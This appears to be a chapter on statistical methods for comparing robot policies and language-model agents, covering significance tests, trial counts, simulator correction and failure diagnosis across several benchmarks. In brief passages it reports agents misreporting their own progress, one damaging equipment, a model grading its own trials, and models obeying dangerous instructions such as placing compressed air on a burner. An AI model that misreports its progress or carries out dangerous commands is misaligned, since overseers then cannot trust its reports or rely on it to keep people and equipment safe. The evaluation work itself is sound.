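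With five trials per model, Fisher's exact test gives a p-value below 0.05 only if the two models pass 5 and 0 trials, 5 and 1, or 4 and 0. With 20 trials each, a model that passes 10 differs significantly from one that passes 3 (p = 0.04) but not from one that passes 4 (p = 0.10).

Calculating one interval for the difference between two systems is better than checking whether their separate intervals overlap. People often use the overlap check, but it is too strict. The Wilson interval for 10 out of 20 is 30% to 70%, and for 3 out of 20 it is 5% to 36%. These overlap, yet Fisher's test finds a difference.

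### Did robotics training help Gemini?

Butter-Bench included Gemini ER 1.5, a version of Gemini that Google had tuned for reasoning about the physical world. It passed 8 of 30 trials, compared with 12 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Sharrock and colleagues conclude that this kind of training does not improve a model's score on the benchmark.

The simplest interval for a difference between success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ is

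*p*₁ − *p*₂ ± 1.96 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂)

For the two Geminis the difference is 13 points, with an interval of −10 to +37. With few trials this formula has the same faults as the usual formula for one rate. A safer method uses the ends of the two Wilson intervals, written here as *l* and *u*:

- lower end: *p*₁ − *p*₂ − √((*p*₁ − *l*₁)² + (*u*₂ − *p*₂)²)
- upper end: *p*₁ − *p*₂ + √((*u*₁ − *p*₁)² + (*p*₂ − *l*₂)²)

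This gives a range of −10 to +35 points. Both calculations treat the 30 trials as independent, although they came from only six tasks. Even with that assumption, the results are compatible with the tuned model being 10 points better than Gemini 2.5 Pro or more than 30 points worse, so they don't support a claim that the training made no difference. On Search, both models passed every trial, so the tuned model had no room to do better.

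The larger problem is that nobody outside Google knows which model the tuning started from, and more trials wouldn't fix that. In its report, Google says only that Gemini ER 1.5 builds on the latest generation of Gemini. Sharrock and colleagues note that it responds about as fast as Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model that they didn't test. If the tuning started from Flash, it could have raised the score considerably and still left it below Pro's. To learn what the tuning does, an experimenter would have to run the same base model with and without it.

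A claim of "no difference" also needs a stated margin. Suppose both versions have a true pass rate of 35%, and a team wants to show that their rates are within 10 percentage points of each other. The team would need about 390 trials of each version to have an 80% chance of showing this. A high p-value from 30 trials doesn't show that the versions perform equally, because a test that small can easily miss a real difference.

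### How many trials a comparison needs

The power of a test is its chance of detecting a difference that really exists. Teams usually aim for 80%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. By the normal approximation, the number of trials per system is

(1.96 × √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)))² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p̄* is the average of the two true rates. The last column shows how little five trials can do.

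| True success rates | Trials per system for 80% power | Chance that Fisher's test detects the gap with 5 trials each |
|---|---|---|
| 20% and 80% | 10 | 38% |
| 30% and 70% | 24 | 15% |
| 40% and 60% | 97 | 5% |
| 45% and 55% | 392 | 2% |
| 80% and 95% | 76 | under 1% |
| 27% and 40% (the two Geminis' scores) | about 195 | 2% |

Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of trials needed. Fisher's test needs slightly more trials than the formula gives, about 13 instead of 10 in the top row and 107 instead of 97 for comparing 40% with 60%.

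A test this weak also exaggerates the gaps it detects. With five trials each, an observed gap must be at least 80 points to count as significant, so if the true gap is 20 points, any significant result will overstate it at least fourfold.

### People against models on Butter-Bench

Three people averaged 95% across the six tasks, or about 17 of 18 trials if each tried every task once. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 12 of 30. Fisher's test comparing the two gives a p-value of about 0.0002, and the interval for the difference is 28 to 71 percentage points, so chance doesn't explain the gap. Picking the best of six models after seeing the scores tends to overstate that model's performance, so the true gap may be larger.

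The calculation is less exact than it looks, because three people did all 18 human trials. They didn't know the layout beforehand, but unlike the models, they could remember it from one task to the next. Still, that advantage would have to be large to produce a 54-point gap.

On the Absence task, where the robot had to notice that someone had left their desk, the six models failed all 30 trials and all three people passed. If three successes fell at random among the 33 trials, the chance that people would get all three is 1 in 5,456. Counting each model's five trials as one result, because they test the same model, still gives a p-value of 0.012.

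Neither p-value shows what caused the results. A flaw shared by all 30 trials, such as a camera angle that hid the empty chair, would have produced the same counts. One possible cause is the models' standing instruction to ask questions only when necessary, since the most obvious way to pass was to ask where the person had gone. Gemini ER 1.5's results are some evidence against this explanation, because it asked too many questions on the end-to-end task and still failed Absence five times. Testing the explanation properly would require repeating the task without that instruction, rather than running more trials with it.

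### Many comparisons at once

Comparing every pair of six models takes 15 tests. If all six were equally good and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or 54%. The tests aren't independent, because each model appears in five of them, but the risk is still far above 5%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted risk of a false positive by the number of tests, so each pair would need a p-value below 0.05/15, or 0.0033. By Fisher's test, no pair of Butter-Bench models falls below that threshold on total score. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro's 12 successes against Llama 4 Maverick's 2 give a p-value of 0.0048, though a less cautious test might just find that difference significant. The benchmark provides good evidence that people did better than the models, but surprisingly little evidence of how the models rank.

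Comparing models on single tasks allows 90 possible tests, and some could give low p-values by chance. Grok 4 succeeded four times on Infer and Claude never did, which gives a p-value of 0.048. This would be stronger evidence if someone had predicted the difference. A team can avoid much of this problem by naming one or two main comparisons in advance and treating the rest as suggestions for later experiments.

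Larger studies have the same difficulty. Leet and colleagues tested language models on two-armed robots, and Gemini 4 Argon finished first, 0.13 points ahead of Claude Opus 5.5. When they resampled their trials 20,000 times, Gemini set a new record in only 45% of the resamples. The estimated time for performance to double was about 53 days in the resamples where Gemini set a record and about 42 days in the others.

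### Testing from matched starting conditions

Some starting positions are easier than others, so giving each system its own positions adds noise. Running both systems from the same positions lets a team use McNemar's test, which ignores every position where both passed or both failed. If the systems are equally good, each is equally likely to be the one that passed from any remaining position.

Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra one worked demonstration of each simulated task, recorded in a different layout, and compared the results with earlier trials without a demonstration. The comparison covered 340 matched pairs, ten layouts for each of 34 tasks. Image demonstrations turned 31 failures into successes and 48 successes into failures. A split at least that uneven would occur in about 7% of sets of 79 coin tosses. Text demonstrations turned 18 failures into successes and 52 successes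 into failures, and a split at least that uneven would occur in fewer than 0.01% of sets of 70 tosses.

Text demonstrations very probably hurt performance in this set-up. The evidence that images hurt is weaker, particularly because layouts of the same task aren't independent. Counted by task, images helped on 7 and hurt on 12, which could easily be chance. Pairing did sharpen the comparison, since the p-value for images was 0.07 with pairing and would have been 0.13 without it.

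Matching positions across conditions can mislead if a team chooses the positions by their results. Zhang and colleagues tested Astra with altered cameras and controls on eight layouts that it had already solved. The score without alterations was therefore 8 out of 8, and alterations could lower it but not raise it. Astra had passed 84% of all 50 layouts of this task, so repeating those eight without alterations might have produced only seven successes. It passed six with mirrored images, which is weak evidence of harm. It passed three with only one wrist camera, and a system with an 84% success rate would pass three or fewer only about 0.4% of the time. Rerunning the eight layouts without alterations would have given a fairer baseline.

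### Why adding trials until a result appears is misleading

Suppose two equally good systems each run 20 trials and the p-value is 0.12. The team adds ten trials, tests again, and continues until the p-value drops below 0.05 or the money runs out. Each test adds another chance of finding a difference that isn't there. For a test statistic that follows a bell curve, testing five times at equal intervals raises the risk of a false alarm from 5% to 14%, and testing twenty times raises it to 25%. When Snyder and colleagues applied Barnard's test repeatedly to simulated trials as they accumulated, its false alarm rate also exceeded the permitted level.

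Sequential tests avoid this problem, and Snyder and colleagues developed one called STEP for pass-or-fail trials. Before testing, the team sets the total risk of a false alarm and the maximum number of trials. STEP spreads the risk evenly across rounds of one trial per system, so with a 5% risk and at most 200 trials per system, each round adds 0.025%. After 20 rounds, the total chance of having stopped wrongly is at most 0.5%. A computer works out beforehand which pairs of scores justify stopping after each round. It includes as many pairs as it can while keeping the risk within the limit for every success rate the two systems might share.

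STEP saves many trials when one system is much better than the other. In a towel-folding test, an early version of a robot policy passed 56% of 50 trials and a later version passed 92%. STEP would have stopped after 21 trials of each. With a smaller difference, it reached no decision after 100 trials in each of two sets of scenes, where one policy put a carrot on a plate 68% and 59% of the time. Snyder and colleagues estimate that the team would have needed to allow up to 500. STEP used up to 40% fewer trials than earlier sequential tests.

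Their later method, N-SCORE, which they present in *Beyond Binary Success*, also handles graded scores. It works like a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets that the new system is better. After each pair of trials, it multiplies the money by

1 + *ξ* × (new system's score − old system's score)

where *ξ* is the share of the money at stake, chosen before the pair runs. If the new system is no better, the gambler can't expect to profit, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. Reaching $20 therefore justifies a claim at the 5% level, however many times the team has looked. With pass-or-fail scores and half the money at stake each time, eight wins in a row would be enough. Staking everything would need only five, but one loss would end the game.

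Snyder and colleagues applied these methods to existing results to see when they would have stopped:

| Tests | Fixed number of trials | STEP, pass-or-fail | N-SCORE, graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five tasks on real robots | 500 | 376 | 286 |
| Five simulated tasks | 2,000 | 1,280 | 598 |

Both methods still require independent trials, and STEP's maximum number of trials must not change once the team has set it. Early stopping tends to happen when the better system has been lucky, so the observed gap is probably too large. An accurate estimate of the gap requires more trials.

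### How careful teams compare systems now

The Toyota Research Institute has one of the most careful published protocols. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) reports 1,800 physical trials, with 50 for each combination of task, policy and condition. Operators ran the policies in random order without knowing which was which. The team aimed for tasks that policies would pass about half the time, because two systems that both score near zero or near 100% are hard to tell apart. Some scores still landed well away from 50%.

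In the institute's charts, each system has a letter beside it, and systems that share a letter can't be told apart statistically. The letters are a good way to stop readers from taking a ranking too literally, though a shared letter doesn't prove that two systems are equal. The intervals describe one trained copy of each policy and don't account for random variation between training runs. A result can therefore show that one copy is better than another without showing that its training method is better.

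Language-model tests are usually smaller. In *Inspect Robots*, Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026) present free software for such tests. They tried it on five models and four tasks, with 20 trials of each combination. At medium reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 33 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 24 points higher than Opus 5. For scores between 0 and 100, the margin of error on the difference between two 80-trial averages is at most about 16 points, so both gaps are too large to be chance on those four tasks.

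Twenty trials were also enough for some safety comparisons. Four of six models refused to stab a baby doll in most trials. No model refused any of the other three dangerous instructions more than once in 20 trials. One of those instructions was to put a can of compressed air on a burner.

Scoring the trials needs as much care as running them. Human evaluators assessed the *Inspect Robots* trials, but in the larger study of nine models by Leet and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra graded the video of every trial, including its own. This saves a lot of labour and may be accurate. But a model that grades a comparison it takes part in could favour its own way of working, so people should rescore a random sample of each model's trials.

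A ranking can also depend on how the benchmark weights its tasks. In simulation, GPT-6 Astra averaged 22.5% on RoboDojo, and DM0.5, the best robot-trained policy, averaged 19.3%. Zhang and colleagues report that Astra passed 31% of trials in the category of open-ended instructions, where DM0.5 passed 2%. Across the other four categories, DM0.5 averaged 23.7% and Astra 20.4%. Astra also received a written description of each task and its scoring stages, which the robot-trained policies did not. For a buyer with a particular job in mind, results on the most similar tasks are more useful than the average. Astra passed 60% of trials at pushing a T-shaped block into place, where every robot-trained policy passed less than 1%, but it passed only 2% at building a tower, where one robot-trained policy passed 79%.

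### Trials that end in damage

Zhang and colleagues stopped their physical tests of Astra after it damaged equipment. They kept 33 trials from 12 tasks, one to four per task, and one trial was a full success. That 3% is not comparable with the 24% that the best robot-trained policy scored on all 18 physical tasks, because the 33 trials are only those that remained after the safety stop. Zhang and colleagues rightly call them a selected sample. The trials do show that this system, with those controls, was too dangerous to keep testing.

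Dropping trials lost to damage would favor the system that caused the damage. Suppose two systems are each due to run 20 trials. System A passes 12 of 20 (60%). System B passes 9 of its first 13 (69%), then breaks a gripper on the fourteenth, and the team stops.

| How the team counts system B | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Leave out the damaged trial | 9 of 13 (69%) |
| Count the damaged trial as a failure | 9 of 14 (64%) |
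| Also count the six missing trials as failures | 9 of 20 (45%) |
| Count the six missing trials as successes | 15 of 20 (75%) |

System A's 60% lies between the two extremes, so the success rates don't show which system is better. The team should say so and report the damage separately, as one incident in 14 trials against none in 20.

If a system's own commands damage the robot, the trial should count as a failure, because a robot that breaks its gripper hasn't done the job. If a cable fails for unrelated reasons, the team can repeat the trial, and someone who doesn't know which system was running should make that decision. With graded scores, the trial can keep the credit it earned before the fault. Leet and colleagues treat a hardware fault, such as an overheated arm, as one of the normal ways a trial can end and score the furthest stage the robot reached.

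It is better to prevent damage. *Inspect Robots*, by Leet and colleagues, describes software with guards, which are checks that can limit, change or reject a command before the robot moves. The software also records why each trial ended. Both systems in a comparison should run with the same guards, and the team should report how often each system triggered them. Otherwise, a model that repeatedly sent commands that would drive the gripper into the table could look as safe as one that never did.

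## Adding simulated trials and checking them on hardware

Zhang and colleagues ran 2,100 trials of GPT-6 Astra in simulation, compared with 33 on hardware. A simulator also returns every object to its exact starting position, so two systems can start from identical scenes, and a team can change the lighting while everything else stays the same. Simulated trials of language models still take time. Berman and colleagues needed 6 to 12 hours per model to run a set of 200 simulated arm trials.

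### What a simulator leaves out

*AutoEval* (Zhou, Atreya and colleagues, 2025) lists several reasons why robots behave differently in simulation. Contact, collisions and friction are hard to compute accurately. Even a perfect physics program would need numbers that nobody can measure exactly, such as the delay in each motor. Real sensor readings are noisy and delayed, simulated lighting and textures look different from real ones, and cloth and liquids are especially hard to simulate. A simulator that pauses while a language model reasons also hides how slow the model is.

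People are probably harder to simulate than cloth. Sharrock and colleagues avoided simulation in Butter-Bench, arguing that it doesn't reliably predict the messiness of the real world or capture social interactions. This is a good reason to use a real office for the Absence and Wait tasks, which depend on what people do, but a weaker one for Plan, which depends mostly on reading a map. A few hundred simulated runs could have shown how often each model directs the robot through walls, although probably not whether the real robot tends to drift around the corner.

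### Correcting the simulator with paired trials

If a team reports only the success rate from its simulator, any bias in the simulator will bias the result, however many trials the team runs. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) correct this bias with SureSim, which adapts a statistical method called prediction-powered inference to robots.

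The team first draws many scenes at random from the range its claim covers and runs the robot in all of them in simulation. It then picks a few of those scenes at random and runs the robot there on hardware too. The estimate is

mean of the simulated results + mean of (real result − simulated result) in the paired scenes

Suppose the robot passes 70% of 1,000 simulated trials. In 20 paired scenes, it passes 13 in simulation and 10 on hardware, so the simulated pass rate is 15 points too high. Subtracting those points from 70% gives a corrected estimate of 55%.

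If the paired scenes are separate from the other simulated ones, the variance of this estimate is

variance of simulated results/*N* + variance of the paired differences/*n*

where *N* is the number of simulated trials and *n* the number of pairs. Using only the hardware trials, the variance would be the variance of the real results divided by *n*. With plenty of simulated trials the first term almost disappears, so simulation helps only if the paired differences vary less than the real results do. The variance of the differences is

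σ²(real) + σ²(sim) − 2*ρ* × σ(real) × σ(sim)

where each σ is a standard deviation and *ρ* is the correlation between real and simulated results in the same scene. The simulator's average error doesn't appear in this formula, because the correction removes it. A simulator is useful if it predicts which scenes the robot will pass, even if it is too generous overall.

The table shows the effect for a robot that passes half its trials both in simulation and on hardware, with 20 pairs and 1,000 other simulated trials. The 20 hardware trials alone would give a standard error of 11 percentage points.

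| Pairs in which simulator and hardware agree | Correlation | Standard error | Hardware trials that would be equally precise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.9 | 5 points | 91 |
| 75% | 0.5 | 11 points | 20 |
| 65% | 0.3 | 13 points | 14 |

A simulator that predicts three out of four results correctly does not improve the estimate here. With 65% agreement, the team would get a better estimate by ignoring the simulations.

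Twenty pairs are also too few to tell which row applies. If the simulator and the hardware agree in 15 of them, the Wilson interval for the true agreement rate is 53% to 89%. The team can't calculate one interval with simulation and one without, then report whichever is narrower, because that raises the chance that the reported interval misses the true value. One version of SureSim accounts for this by assigning three quarters of the permitted risk of error to the combined interval and one quarter to the hardware-only interval.

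### What SureSim saved

Badithela and colleagues tested SureSim on one robot arm that picked up and put down about 120 objects, most of them toy kitchen items. They made a 3D model of each object from a single photograph. They tested two policies. One was trained only to put a tomato on a plate, and they tested it on other objects. The other was π0, which they had trained further on seven objects. Both policies received partial credit for steps such as a successful grasp. For each real starting position, they averaged 20 simulated runs from slightly different positions, because a single simulated run predicted the result of a single real run poorly.

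The standard errors below come from applying the formula to the variances they report, with 60 paired results in each case.

| Test | Correlation | Hardware only | With unlimited simulated trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy | 0.70 | 4.2 points | 3.0 points |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | 4.8 points | 3.9 points |
| π0, without the hardest position | −0.05 | 1.5 points | 2.2 points |

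In the last test π0 averaged 98% on hardware, so there was hardly any variation left for the simulator to predict.

SureSim saved over 25% of the hardware trials in the first test, over 20% in the second and none in the third. These savings are for 90% confidence intervals, with up to 700 extra simulated objects in the first test and about 2,100 in the second. Under the variance formula alone, the savings would be larger, at about 48% and 35%. Part of the difference is probably because SureSim's intervals are valid for any number of trials. Each of the tomato policy's 60 results was an average of five physical attempts, so the arm made 300 attempts. A team with only 20 trials of a wheeled robot may not save a quarter of them.

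The method also requires the extra simulated scenes to come from the same population as the real ones. Badithela and colleagues took their extra objects from public libraries and removed types with no real counterpart. With four starting positions, π0 averaged 82.0% on simulated copies of the real objects but 77.2% on the extra ones. Adding the paired correction of half a percentage point gives a combined estimate of about 78%, compared with 82.5% on hardware. The gap could be chance, but if the library objects were harder, the paired trials can't correct for that.

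### A walking robot in a real office

Berman and colleagues repeated one of their simulated navigation tasks on a physical Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot. The robot started about 25 feet from an overturned table marked with a blue X, facing away, and had to walk to within a metre of the table. They couldn't run enough physical trials to estimate success rates, but they say the results "generally aligned" with the simulation. In both settings, the most common failure was stopping too far from the table. Older models also missed the table to one side, and some claimed to be getting closer while they were walking away from it.

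Laying a depth heatmap over the camera picture was little use on hardware, as in simulation. Claude Opus 4.6 often discussed what the colours meant, but at a corridor turn with some plants and a water cooler, it steered towards the obstacles instead of the open space.

Some of the most interesting failures depended on details of the building. For example, a reflection made Grok 4.1 Fast charge at a glass door, which could not have happened in a simulated arena without glass. A single physical run can therefore be worth doing even if it gives almost no information about the success rate, because it can show that a dangerous failure is possible.

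Berman and colleagues also tested whether models could steer a robot around one loop of the office corridors using only the camera. Every model failed, whatever harness or help it had. Some went past openings, and others continued as if they had turned into a corridor when they hadn't. Having a person steer with the same pictures and commands would show how much of this failure is due to the models.

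"Generally aligned" is a judgement about the kinds of failure, so it can't be used to calculate the correction that prediction-powered inference needs. To get that correction, the team would have to choose perhaps 20 starting positions and headings at random, run each one both in simulation and in the office, and record every result.

### Getting more trials from real robots

A team can also run physical trials with less human work. *AutoEval* automates the two jobs that usually require a person, judging the result and resetting the scene. Zhou and colleagues train a vision model to judge results, using about 1,000 images of success and failure, and a robot policy to reset the scene, using about 100 demonstrations of someone putting things back. Other software restarts failed motors and calls a person if an object falls out of reach. Setting up a new task takes less than five hours.

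*AutoEval* compared its automated tests with tests run by people, using six policies and five tasks, with 50 trials of each combination. The two sets of success rates had an average correlation of 0.94. In one 24-hour run, a single robot completed about 850 trials and needed help three times. The paper estimates that the run took three minutes of a person's time, compared with about 16 hours for the same number of trials by hand.

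But the automation introduced its own errors. After about eight hours, the cheap arm's motors overheated and the scores drifted, so the researchers now pause the robot for 20 minutes every six hours. In a check of 50 trials, the system wrongly counted three as successes. It also reruns any trial in which a motor fails, often because the arm hit something hard. Rerunning these trials is reasonable for comparing gentle policies, but it would inflate the score of a policy that repeatedly hits the table hard.

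*AutoEval* would help less with a slow language model. Jia and colleagues' agent averaged 38 minutes per trial when turning six dice, and at that speed a robot running nonstop would finish only 38 trials a day. Zhou and colleagues also expect room-sized tasks to be harder to reset and score, so automating an errand like Butter-Bench's would need further work. Partial automation is easier. Once Leet and colleagues had set up a benchmark of four tasks with 20 trials each, running another model took 3 to 8 hours, although people still judged the results.

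*RoboArena* shares the work of evaluation among laboratories. An evaluator chooses any scene and task, then runs two unnamed policies in turn from closely matched starting positions. The evaluator scores each policy's progress from 0 to 100, says which one did better, and explains why. The researchers combine these preferences into a ranking by estimating a strength for each policy and a difficulty for each type of task.

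*RoboArena* tested seven policies at seven universities, using 612 comparisons of two policies each. As a reference, the evaluators also ran the other five policies on every task, for 4,284 trials in all. About 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking. The ranking from all 612 matched the reference much better than the ranking from a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks and 44 trials per policy. However, the reference used the same scenes and tasks as the comparisons, which gave *RoboArena* an advantage over the conventional test.

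*RoboArena* is good evidence about which policy is better across many rooms, but not about how often a policy would succeed in one particular room. All the laboratories used the same type of arm. Evaluators also choose their own scenes, which makes it hard to study one factor at a time, such as the camera angle.

### When the agent is a new kind of system

Simulators often rank robot policies correctly. *RoboWorld* (2026) presents a neural network that generates the robot's next camera image after each action. Ranking eight policies with this network took 100 hours of GPU time, and the result closely matched *RoboArena*'s real-world leaderboard. In *YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026), a simulator ranked the better of two policies higher in eight of nine comparisons.

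The ninth comparison shows how a simulator can be wrong about one policy but not another. The first policy passed 40% of its real trials and 37.5% of its simulated ones. The second passed 35% of its real trials but 73.75% of its simulated ones. The 5-point gap in real trials could easily be chance, so the reversed ranking matters less than the simulator's large error on the second policy. Zhou and colleagues found the opposite error with a policy called Open-π0, which did very badly at moving a toy aubergine to a sink in simulation but usually succeeded on the real robot.

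Some measures of agreement miss such errors. Zhou and colleagues use one that compares each policy with the policies that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it, takes the largest gap in real success rate, and averages these gaps across all policies. For the two policies in the ninth comparison, this average would be only 5 points, although the simulator overstated one policy's success rate by almost 39 points.

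If the simulator's error depends on the policy, it may be very different for a new kind of agent. A VLA might fail in simulation because the textures look wrong, while a language model trained on many kinds of images might be unaffected. The simulator might also fail to reveal a language model's worst faults. In Zhang and colleagues' simulated tests, GPT-6 Astra's moves counted toward the step limit, but its thinking time did not. Simulated collisions also can't break a real gripper, and damage ended the physical tests.

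RoboDojo includes both simulated and physical tasks. Three robot-trained policies rank in the same order on both, with success rates of 11.9%, 6.9% and 1.1% in simulation and 24.4%, 12.8% and 7.2% on hardware. The orders would match by chance one time in six, so this is weak evidence that the simulator ranks such policies correctly, and even weaker evidence that it ranks Astra correctly. Astra came first in simulation, but its few physical trials are a selected sample, so they can't be used to check that ranking. Zhang and colleagues say their results don't show that the ranking transfers to hardware.

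*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) argues that researchers should validate a simulator with paired trials instead of trusting it because it looks realistic. For a new kind of agent, the paired trials should include that agent and at least one older system. Suppose a VLA passes 12 of 20 scenes in simulation and 11 of the same scenes on hardware, while a new agent passes 14 in simulation and 6 on hardware. The simulator overstates the VLA's success rate by 5 percentage points and the new agent's by 40. If simulation and hardware disagreed in 3 of the VLA's scenes and 10 of the new agent's, the 35-point difference between these errors has a rough 95% interval of 4 to 66 points. The team should then stop using the simulator to compare the two, and should base any correction to the new agent's score on that agent's own paired trials.

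Before using the robot, the team can make the simulation harder by letting the world keep moving while the model computes its next action, and by counting any collision above a set force as a failure. If the new agent then falls from first place to fifth, its lead depended on conditions that the hardware won't provide. During the first physical trials, someone should be ready to stop the robot, as *RoboArena* requires for every new policy.

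## Finding which part of the system causes the failures

If a new agent fails 14 of 20 hardware trials, the count doesn't show whether it misjudged where things were, planned badly or dropped them. Reading the traces helps, but a wrong estimate of a cup's position can look the same on video as a badly aimed movement. An intervention changes only one part of the test to see whether that part causes the failures. For example, a team could give the model the cup's exact position and run the same trials again. If the model now picks up the cup, its estimate of the position was probably the problem.

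### Why an intervention needs a plain rerun

A model may pass a task on a second attempt without any help. Suppose it has a 30% chance of passing each of 20 tasks and fails 14 of them. If the team reruns those 14 with an aid that does nothing, the model will pass about four, and the aid will seem to have fixed more than a quarter of the failures. The team should therefore also rerun the 14 tasks without the aid and compare the results. The team can't easily predict from the first run how many tasks will pass without help, because a model that always fails the same 14 tasks would get the same first score and then pass none of them.

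Both reruns should include the tasks that the model passed the first time, since an aid can also make it fail. If the reruns start from the same scenes, the team can use a paired test.

Giving help can also change a model's behaviour in ways unrelated to what the help says. An extra message might prompt the model to check its work, for example. To control for this, *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026), a study of how to diagnose failures in long computer tasks, runs each task with no message, with information about the suspected obstacle, and with a placebo, which is a message of the same form with no useful content. The main comparison is between the useful message and the placebo.

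A simulator also lets researchers change a single action and measure the effect. *ReplayRCA* (2026) restores the state just before a suspected mistake, substitutes a different action and lets the same agent continue. It runs both the substitute and the original action several times from that state, and takes the difference between their success rates as the effect of the substitution. On a physical robot, someone would have to rebuild the earlier scene by hand, which is feasible for a cup on a table but not for a ball in flight.

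### The Embodied First Exam

Wang and colleagues used interventions on a large scale in the *Embodied First Exam*. Its Privileged setting gives an agent the simulator's full state and unlimited restarts. In the Standard setting, the agent gets only the robot's sensors and usually no restarts. In a third setting, Realtime, the world keeps moving while the agent reasons. All settings of a task have the same starting scene, success rule and time limit.

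On the same 391 tasks, GPT-6 Astra's score fell from 77% in the Privileged setting to 30% in the Standard one. About two thirds of its Standard failures were on tasks that it solved in the Privileged setting. The settings differ in several ways, and the two scores don't show which of these differences caused the drop. The researchers therefore added features of the Privileged setting to the Standard interface and ran the tasks again.

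| What GPT-6 Astra had | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Ordinary interface | 28% |
| Ordinary interface, without being told when it had succeeded | 31% |
| Exact state of every object | 45% |
| Unlimited resets and saved states | 53% |
| Exact state, resets and saved states | 68% |
| Privileged setting | 77% |

The ordinary score here is 28% rather than 30% because 50 of the tasks ran in Realtime, where timing is essential to the task.

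The run without the success message served as only an approximate rerun because the agent had to decide for itself when it had finished. This might have made the tasks slightly harder, so a true rerun might have passed a few more. The approximate rerun's score was only 3 points from the original, so the gains of 17 points from the exact state and 25 points from resets are much too large to be ordinary variation between runs.

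The remaining gap between 68% and 77% may exist because the agent in the Privileged setting can also advance the physics one step at a time and use ready-made planning functions.

The rerun was even more useful for interpreting particular kinds of failure. Wang and colleagues divided the tasks into stages and classed some as precise, meaning they need a tight fit, an exact position or path, or contact with a moving object. Coarse stages need only a grasp, a rough location, or an open or closed door. GPT-6 Astra failed some Standard tests at precise stages and others at coarse stages. The next table shows how many of each it passed in later runs.

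| Later run | Of 91 failures at precise stages | Of 97 failures at coarse stages |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate rerun | 19% | 14% |
| Exact state | 21% | 34% |
| Resets and saved states | 36% | 44% |
| Exact state, resets and saved states | 47% | 67% |
| Privileged setting | 73% | 60% |

The exact state fixed about two more of the 91 precise failures than the rerun did. Without the rerun for comparison, it would seem to have fixed a fifth of them. At coarse stages, it fixed about 20 percentage points more than the rerun, which is a substantial effect.

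Exact positions can still help with precise work. When the agent already had resets, adding the exact state raised its success on the precise failures from 36% to 47%. Sixteen failures passed in only one of those two runs, and 13 of them passed in the run with both aids. Chance would produce a split this uneven only about 2% of the time. Perhaps knowing exactly where a hole is doesn't help much if the agent gets only one try at putting a peg in it.

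### What resets change

The 53% score with resets includes successes that came after a reset, so it isn't the agent's success rate on first attempts. Only 14% of the successes in that run came in the first episode, before any reset. Another 66% came in episodes that started from a saved state, usually so that the agent could retry a hard stage without repeating the whole task.

After a real robot drops a glass, no laboratory can restore the scene exactly. An experiment that adds resets therefore tests whether the agent can find a solution by practising in an identical scene, rather than whether it can do the task. The result is useful to a team that plans to work out a motion in simulation and then copy it to a robot, but much less useful for predicting how a robot will perform in a kitchen it has never seen.

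A comparison using a simulated football match has a different problem: it changes too many things at once. In the Standard setting, agents had a graphics processor, a training library, copies of the match to train in and an example of how to train a walking policy. Of 12 attempts, 10 trained a policy and three won. In the other version, agents had none of these resources, and none of 12 attempts trained a policy or won. The extra resources clearly led agents to train policies, but the comparison can't show which resource mattered, as Wang and colleagues point out. The difference in wins is also small enough to be chance.

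### Swapping the harness

The researchers also ran three models in different harnesses on the full set of 456 Standard tests:

| Model | Codex (OpenAI) | Claude Code (Anthropic) | Antigravity (Google) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 34% | 22% | not run |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 26% | 25% | not run |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 29% | 25% | 24% |

GPT-6 Astra led Claude Opus 5.5 by 8 points in Codex and trailed it by 3 in Claude Code. Someone who tested both models only in Claude Code might have concluded that they were about equally good. The cause of GPT-6 Astra's drop is unclear. Codex and Claude Code each work only with their own company's models, so other models needed an adapter to translate their messages, and the adapter could account for some of the drop.

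When Gemini's content filter blocked a reply, Antigravity ended the session, while Codex retried the request. In Antigravity, only 5% of attempts with a blocked reply passed. Those failures matter to anyone planning to use Antigravity, but they are poor evidence of how well Gemini can control a robot.

### How far these results go

Each agent made one attempt per test. An average over hundreds of tasks can still be fairly precise, but if GPT-6 Astra failed a single task with the ordinary interface and solved it with resets, repeating both attempts might have given different results. The runs with added features used only GPT-6 Astra, and another model might have gained more from the exact state than from resets.

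Of the exam's 1,156 tasks, 392 have no reference solution, so some of those might be impossible in the Standard setting. Nearly all the results come from simulation. In a small physical test, two models each had eight consecutive trials at guiding a metal loop along a bent wire without touching it. GPT-6 Astra's average progress rose from 65% of the wire in its first four trials to 94% in its last four, and Claude Opus 5.5's rose from 35% to 62.5%. The models seem to have learned from earlier trials, but with only one series each, the improvement could be luck.

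### Scoring each stage

A team can use stage-by-stage scoring to find where to intervene. For example, putting a tomato in a closed fridge has three stages: the fridge must be open, then the tomato must be inside, then the fridge must be closed again. The *Embodied First Exam* assigns each failed attempt to the stage of its earliest uncorrected mistake, or to the stage where something irreversible happened, such as a fall.

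A fair comparison divides each agent's failures at a stage by the number of times it reached that stage, because raw counts can mislead when some agents get further than others. Of the eight agents, GPT-6 Astra has the highest proportion of failures that come from losing a grip, but it also reaches more stages that require one. It lost hold of the object in 5.6% of the grasping stages it reached, compared with 7.5% for the other seven agents combined. That difference could be chance, but these rates are not evidence that GPT-6 Astra has a weak grip.

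Agents that fail at the same stage may fail for different reasons. In one task, the robot had to catch a ball in a cup, pour it into a slot and catch it again. Seven of the eight agents made the first catch but failed at the second. Four touched a part of the apparatus they were not allowed to touch, one held the cup too high, and two never got the ball out of the cup. Three agents completed the task in the Privileged setting, so it was possible. An aid for catching alone would probably not have fixed all seven failures.

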